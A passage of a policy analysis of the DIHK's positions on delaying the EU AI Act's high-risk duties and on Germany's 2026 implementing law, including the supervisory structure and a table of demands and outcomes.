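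The same task becomes riskier for the firm if it skips the specialised software. An employee might paste applications into a general-purpose assistant and ask for a ranking. The firm could then become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, and it could hardly fulfil the duties that follow. The DIHK asks whether merely making such an assistant available to the personnel department is enough to make the firm a provider, and how a firm can avoid this. This is probably its best example of how a small firm could take on legal duties without realising it.

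Whether the machine's AI is high-risk depends largely on what it does. Software that predicts when a part will wear out is normally not high-risk. Software that stops the blade when a hand comes near performs a safety function, so it can be high-risk. The DIHK's complaints about the term "safety component" and about double requirements both apply here. The Act lets the firm combine the tests and documents and go through one conformity procedure, but the firm must still meet two sets of requirements.

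The German occupational safety and standardisation commission KAN defends thorough checks for such products. KAN (2026) considers the established product procedures reliable. It finds careful risk assessment especially important when a manufacturer adds high-risk AI to a product that previously worked without it, as the machine builder in this example would.

The DIHK's cost argument is also strongest for the machine. If compliance cost €40,400, the top of the range that Mills reports, a firm that sold 20 machines would have to recover about €2,000 on each, while a competitor that sold 500 would have to recover about €81.

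## Delaying the Act and applying it in Germany

The DIHK wanted the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to start later and the German law implementing the Act to pass sooner. Both happened in the summer of 2026, though not exactly as the DIHK had wanted.

### Before the Digital Omnibus

In its statement of 14 October 2025, five weeks before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the DIHK asked that new duties start only after the necessary guidelines and technical standards had been published, and that firms then get enough time to prepare. It did not ask for a general pause. It called the existing timetable often unreasonable because firms had to comply before they could know exactly what the law required.

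The DIHK did not say how long firms would need. It mentioned a "stop the clock" mechanism, which would halt deadlines already running, only as a demand of individual companies. It also urged the Commission to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems well before the legal deadline of 2 February 2026. In March 2026 the DIHK was still complaining that standards and guides were late or missing.

### The offer of up to 16 months

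The Commission's proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, much as the DIHK had asked. For Annex III uses, the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 16 months after the original date. For Annex I products, the maximum delay was 12 months.

The DIHK responded on 11 March 2026 in *Vereinfachung* (2026). It welcomed the link to standards but thought the proposal created new uncertainty. If the Parliament and the member states failed to agree in time, the old deadline of August 2026 would still apply, so firms had to prepare for both outcomes. (The DIHK refers to Annex I here, but the duties due that August were those for Annex III.) The DIHK wanted legislators to take the postponement out of the package and fast-track it or, alternatively, to fix the transition periods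 and remove the option of an earlier start.

It also asked for a uniform 12-month transition for high-risk AI, twice as long as the Commission had proposed for Annex III. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 October 2026, recruitment software would have had to comply from April 2027 under the Commission's proposal, or from October 2027 with the DIHK's 12 months.

In October, the DIHK asked for the start of the duties to be tied to the standards. In March, it supported that link but also suggested fixed periods, without explaining which mattered more. Tying the duties to the standards protects firms if the standards are late, but nobody knows the start date in advance. A fixed date would let firms plan, though the standards might not be ready by then.

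### Safe-harbour rules

The DIHK combined its call for delay with its demand for a binding safe harbour from liability and fines, because more time would not help a firm that misreads the law.

In March 2026 the DIHK went further and suggested putting SMEs and somewhat larger firms under a simplified regime by default. The full rules would apply only to clearly defined high risks, or where the supervisory authority gave reasons for objecting. This would shift much of the classification work from firms to authorities. In other cases than the clearly defined high risks, an authority would have to notice a problem before the full duties applied.

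The protection from liability is harder to defend than the protection from fines. If recruitment software wrongly rejects applicants even though its provider followed the standard, somebody still bears the loss. The DIHK does not say whether that should be the applicants, the employer that bought the software, or someone else.

The DIHK also supported extending some of the relief for SMEs to "small mid-caps", firms just above the SME limits, and suggested discussing a threshold of 1,000 employees. It argued that growing firms otherwise face a sudden jump in duties. The concern is sensible, but a firm with 900 employees can more easily afford a lawyer than the small businesses on which the DIHK usually bases its case.

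### The BDI and the Munich chamber

The BDI was more specific. Writing for the federation in February 2026, Khubbeeva and Pühl called for all high-risk duties to be postponed by 24 months and fines to be deferred for the same period. They argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and that implementing even one usually takes at least 12 months. Like the DIHK, they wanted a separate fast-track vote. They rejected the flexible mechanism outright because the Commission could trigger it on its own.

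*Vorschläge für eine Verschlankung und Vereinfachung der KI-Verordnung*, a paper by the IHK for Munich and Upper Bavaria, proposes rethinking the AI Act's basic premises and considering whether to suspend the Act, or at least its fines. It also suggests considering whether to delete Articles 8 to 27, the core of the high-risk rules, and rely on liability law instead. The bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models would remain.

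Several passages in the Munich paper and the DIHK's October statement are almost identical, including the proposals for coordinating the AI Act with sector-specific laws. The Munich paper is probably older, since it describes the EU's Apply AI strategy as planned. But the DIHK did not adopt the Munich paper's most radical ideas, and attributed the call to delete high-risk rules only to individual companies.

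This is one example of how the DIHK balances interests. It adopted a regional chamber's technical proposals but took a more moderate position on the law as a whole. Its October statement mentions the more radical view, but not that an IHK shared it.

### The case against delay

Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) opposed reopening the Act. The basic objection to delay is that it leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. If a program ranks a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant has no assurance that the provider has checked the program's training data for bias, or that a competent person at the employer oversees the system. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but an applicant who suspects discrimination would have to find out how the program works, which is difficult without the documentation and logs the Act requires.

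Some of the effect may also be permanent. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. According to Khubbeeva and Pühl, the Commission's proposal clarified that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. A provider that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version after the duties begin without meeting them. Each month of delay adds systems to this group. The DIHK complained in October 2025 that nobody knew which design changes would end the exemption.

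Delay also puts firms that prepared early at a disadvantage. They have already paid for documentation and testing, while competitors that waited can postpone the expense. The DIHK sees a chance that strict rules could turn "AI made in Germany / Europe" into a respected quality label. A firm that hoped to sell on that basis now has to wait longer for the law to distinguish it from its rivals.

The DIHK's best reply is that early duties protect nobody if neither firms nor authorities know how to apply them. This is most convincing for products that need an outside assessment, because manufacturers can't complete it until an authority has designated a body to carry it out. The argument is weaker for most Annex III uses, because providers can assess these systems themselves. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so providers can comply without one, although compliance is then more expensive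 and less certain.

### The final dates

The adopted amendment keeps the latest dates from the Commission's proposal but makes them fixed.

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, latest start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| BDI demand | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Amendment as adopted in 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

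The Commission can no longer bring the duties forward, as both the DIHK and the BDI wanted. But the duties will now start even if standards are missing, so the DIHK lost the condition it had asked for in October 2025. The standards for Annex III uses would have had to be ready by 2 December 2026 to give firms 12 months with them before the duties start.

The amendment also seems to have changed the rules for machinery. The March 2026 draft of the German law still included machinery among the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The published law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), lists the EU machinery regulation separately. This would partly meet the DIHK's request to deal with AI in each sector's own law.

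Some parts of the Act were not delayed. New transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and authorities gained the power to check compliance and punish breaches, as Bitkom explained in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

### What the DIHK wanted from the German law

The digital ministry's draft law was still open for comment in October 2025, two months after the EU deadline for naming the authorities, and the cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The DIHK updated its October statement in February and again in March.

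The DIHK's main demand was a "one-stop shop", a single office that companies could ask and that would consult other authorities if necessary. The draft gave this role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy and telecommunications networks, but left many products with their existing authorities. The DIHK supported using these authorities' expertise but feared that a company with several products would have to deal with several authorities that interpreted the Act differently. It therefore wanted a strong coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, with input from business. One IHK suggested a yearly advisory board that would include SMEs.

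The DIHK also wanted the law to say that authorities should use their discretion to promote innovation as far as possible. It proposed that complaints receive a confirmation within seven days and a result within 30, and that authorities consider a warning before a first fine. By March it was asking that fines apply only once guidelines had been available for long enough and advice centres were fully running.

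The DIHK's best evidence against the government's zero-cost estimate was that the draft German law let BaFin, the financial supervisor, charge supervised firms for its AI checks. The German law itself therefore created a cost. The DIHK suggested capping these charges during the introductory phase.

The DIHK wanted applications for the regulatory sandboxes to be simple and digital, and participants to be free to test several technologies instead of a single use. In March it noted that the bill also gave universities and research institutes priority access, and warned that SMEs could lose out unless the number of places grew.

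The government planned to review the supervisory structure after three years. The DIHK supported a review but came to see three years as the latest acceptable date, and asked for an earlier review with a public consultation.

### The dispute over supervision by the chambers

One demand in the March statement concerned the IHKs. The bill gave AI supervision of some financial firms to whichever authority already supervised them. Trade media had asked whether this included the IHKs, which license insurance brokers and other financial intermediaries. In some states, district and municipal offices do this work. The DIHK estimated that at least 450 offices could become AI supervisors, some in municipalities with just over 1,000 inhabitants.

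The DIHK argued that this was not what the bill meant, and that it would be a bad idea anyway. It said that the IHKs lacked the technical expertise and that imposing sanctions on companies would conflict with their duty to represent business as a whole. Both arguments are strong. But in the same statement the DIHK offered to discuss a newly structured regional supervision by the IHKs, so it did not reject such a role for good.

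### Why it wanted haste in Berlin

The DIHK's two positions on timing are mostly compatible. A late German law leaves companies without an authority to ask and delays the designation of the bodies that carry out outside assessments, but it does not postpone the duties, because they come from an EU regulation. Companies that want more time to prepare also need somebody to answer their questions during that time.

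The German law also settles who can impose fines, so a lobby interested only in avoiding penalties might have welcomed further delay to it. The DIHK tried to resolve this tension by asking for advice to come before fines. That position is consistent, but it would have made enforcement depend on whether the state had finished building its advice centres.

Rushing the German bill also carried a risk. The EU was still changing the AI Act while the Bundestag debated the bill, so a new law might have needed amending almost at once. The DIHK did not discuss this. In the end, the law came late enough to take account of the separate treatment of machinery.

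### The law as adopted

The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 10 July, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) records. It entered into force on 29 July, four days before the start of enforcement.

The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default supervisor and the central office for questions and complaints. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced a sandbox aimed particularly at SMEs. Its AI Service Desk already offers an online tool that gives companies a first estimate of a system's risk level.

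Many other authorities also supervise AI. Existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already oversee, and BaFin supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial activities. State authorities supervise AI used by the states' public bodies and by media companies for journalism or advertising. A separate chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, supervises AI in particularly sensitive areas such as law enforcement, migration and justice. This chamber takes no instructions and must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027.

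In the earlier example, the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore supervise the 40-employee machine builder's recruitment software, while the machinery authority would supervise its machine. The company could send questions about both to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would forward those outside its remit, but this one-stop shop would not extend to supervision.

The Bundesrat wanted more centralisation and asked in March to delete the paragraph that leaves AI in products with the existing authorities, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The final law keeps the paragraph. The DIHK's position was between the Bundesrat's proposal and the final law, because it liked the existing authorities' expertise but feared the overlap.

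### Demands and outcomes

| DIHK demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start only once standards exist | Not met: the new dates apply even if standards are late |
| No earlier start triggered by the Commission | Met |
| Separate fast-track vote on the delay | Partly met: one package, but adopted in time |
| General safe harbour | Not met |
| Quick German law | Partly met: in force before enforcement began, but almost a year after the EU deadline |
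| One contact point | Met |
| Clear division of tasks | Partly met: the law assigns the tasks, but to many authorities |
| Public list of authorities | Met |
| No AI supervision by IHKs | Met: the law excludes the intermediaries they license |
| Duty to use discretion for innovation | Not met in § 2, where the DIHK wanted it |
| Realistic cost estimate | Not met by March 2026, when the DIHK repeated its complaint |
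| Usable sandboxes | Partly met: one is planned for SMEs, but its practical value is still unclear |
| Early review involving business | Partly met: the law provides for a review |
| Fines only after guidance and advice | Partly met: high-risk fines come later, but other breaches are already punishable |

A match in this table doesn't show that the DIHK caused the result. The ministry's draft already gave the Bundesnetzagentur a central role when the DIHK first commented on the draft. The KI Bundesverband also praised the central contact point in its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and Bitkom welcomed the clear responsibilities in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The BDI called for fixed dates and a fast-track vote on the delay 16 days before the DIHK's March statement on the omnibus. In Berlin, the government itself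 had sent the bill to the Bundesrat as especially urgent (Bundesrat, 2026).

The exclusion of insurance brokers and similar intermediaries is the change most likely to reflect the DIHK's direct influence. It is narrow, it appeared after the DIHK had raised the problem, and it covers the same groups the DIHK had listed. But the trade media had raised the problem before the DIHK's statement, and the district and municipal offices had just as much reason to object.
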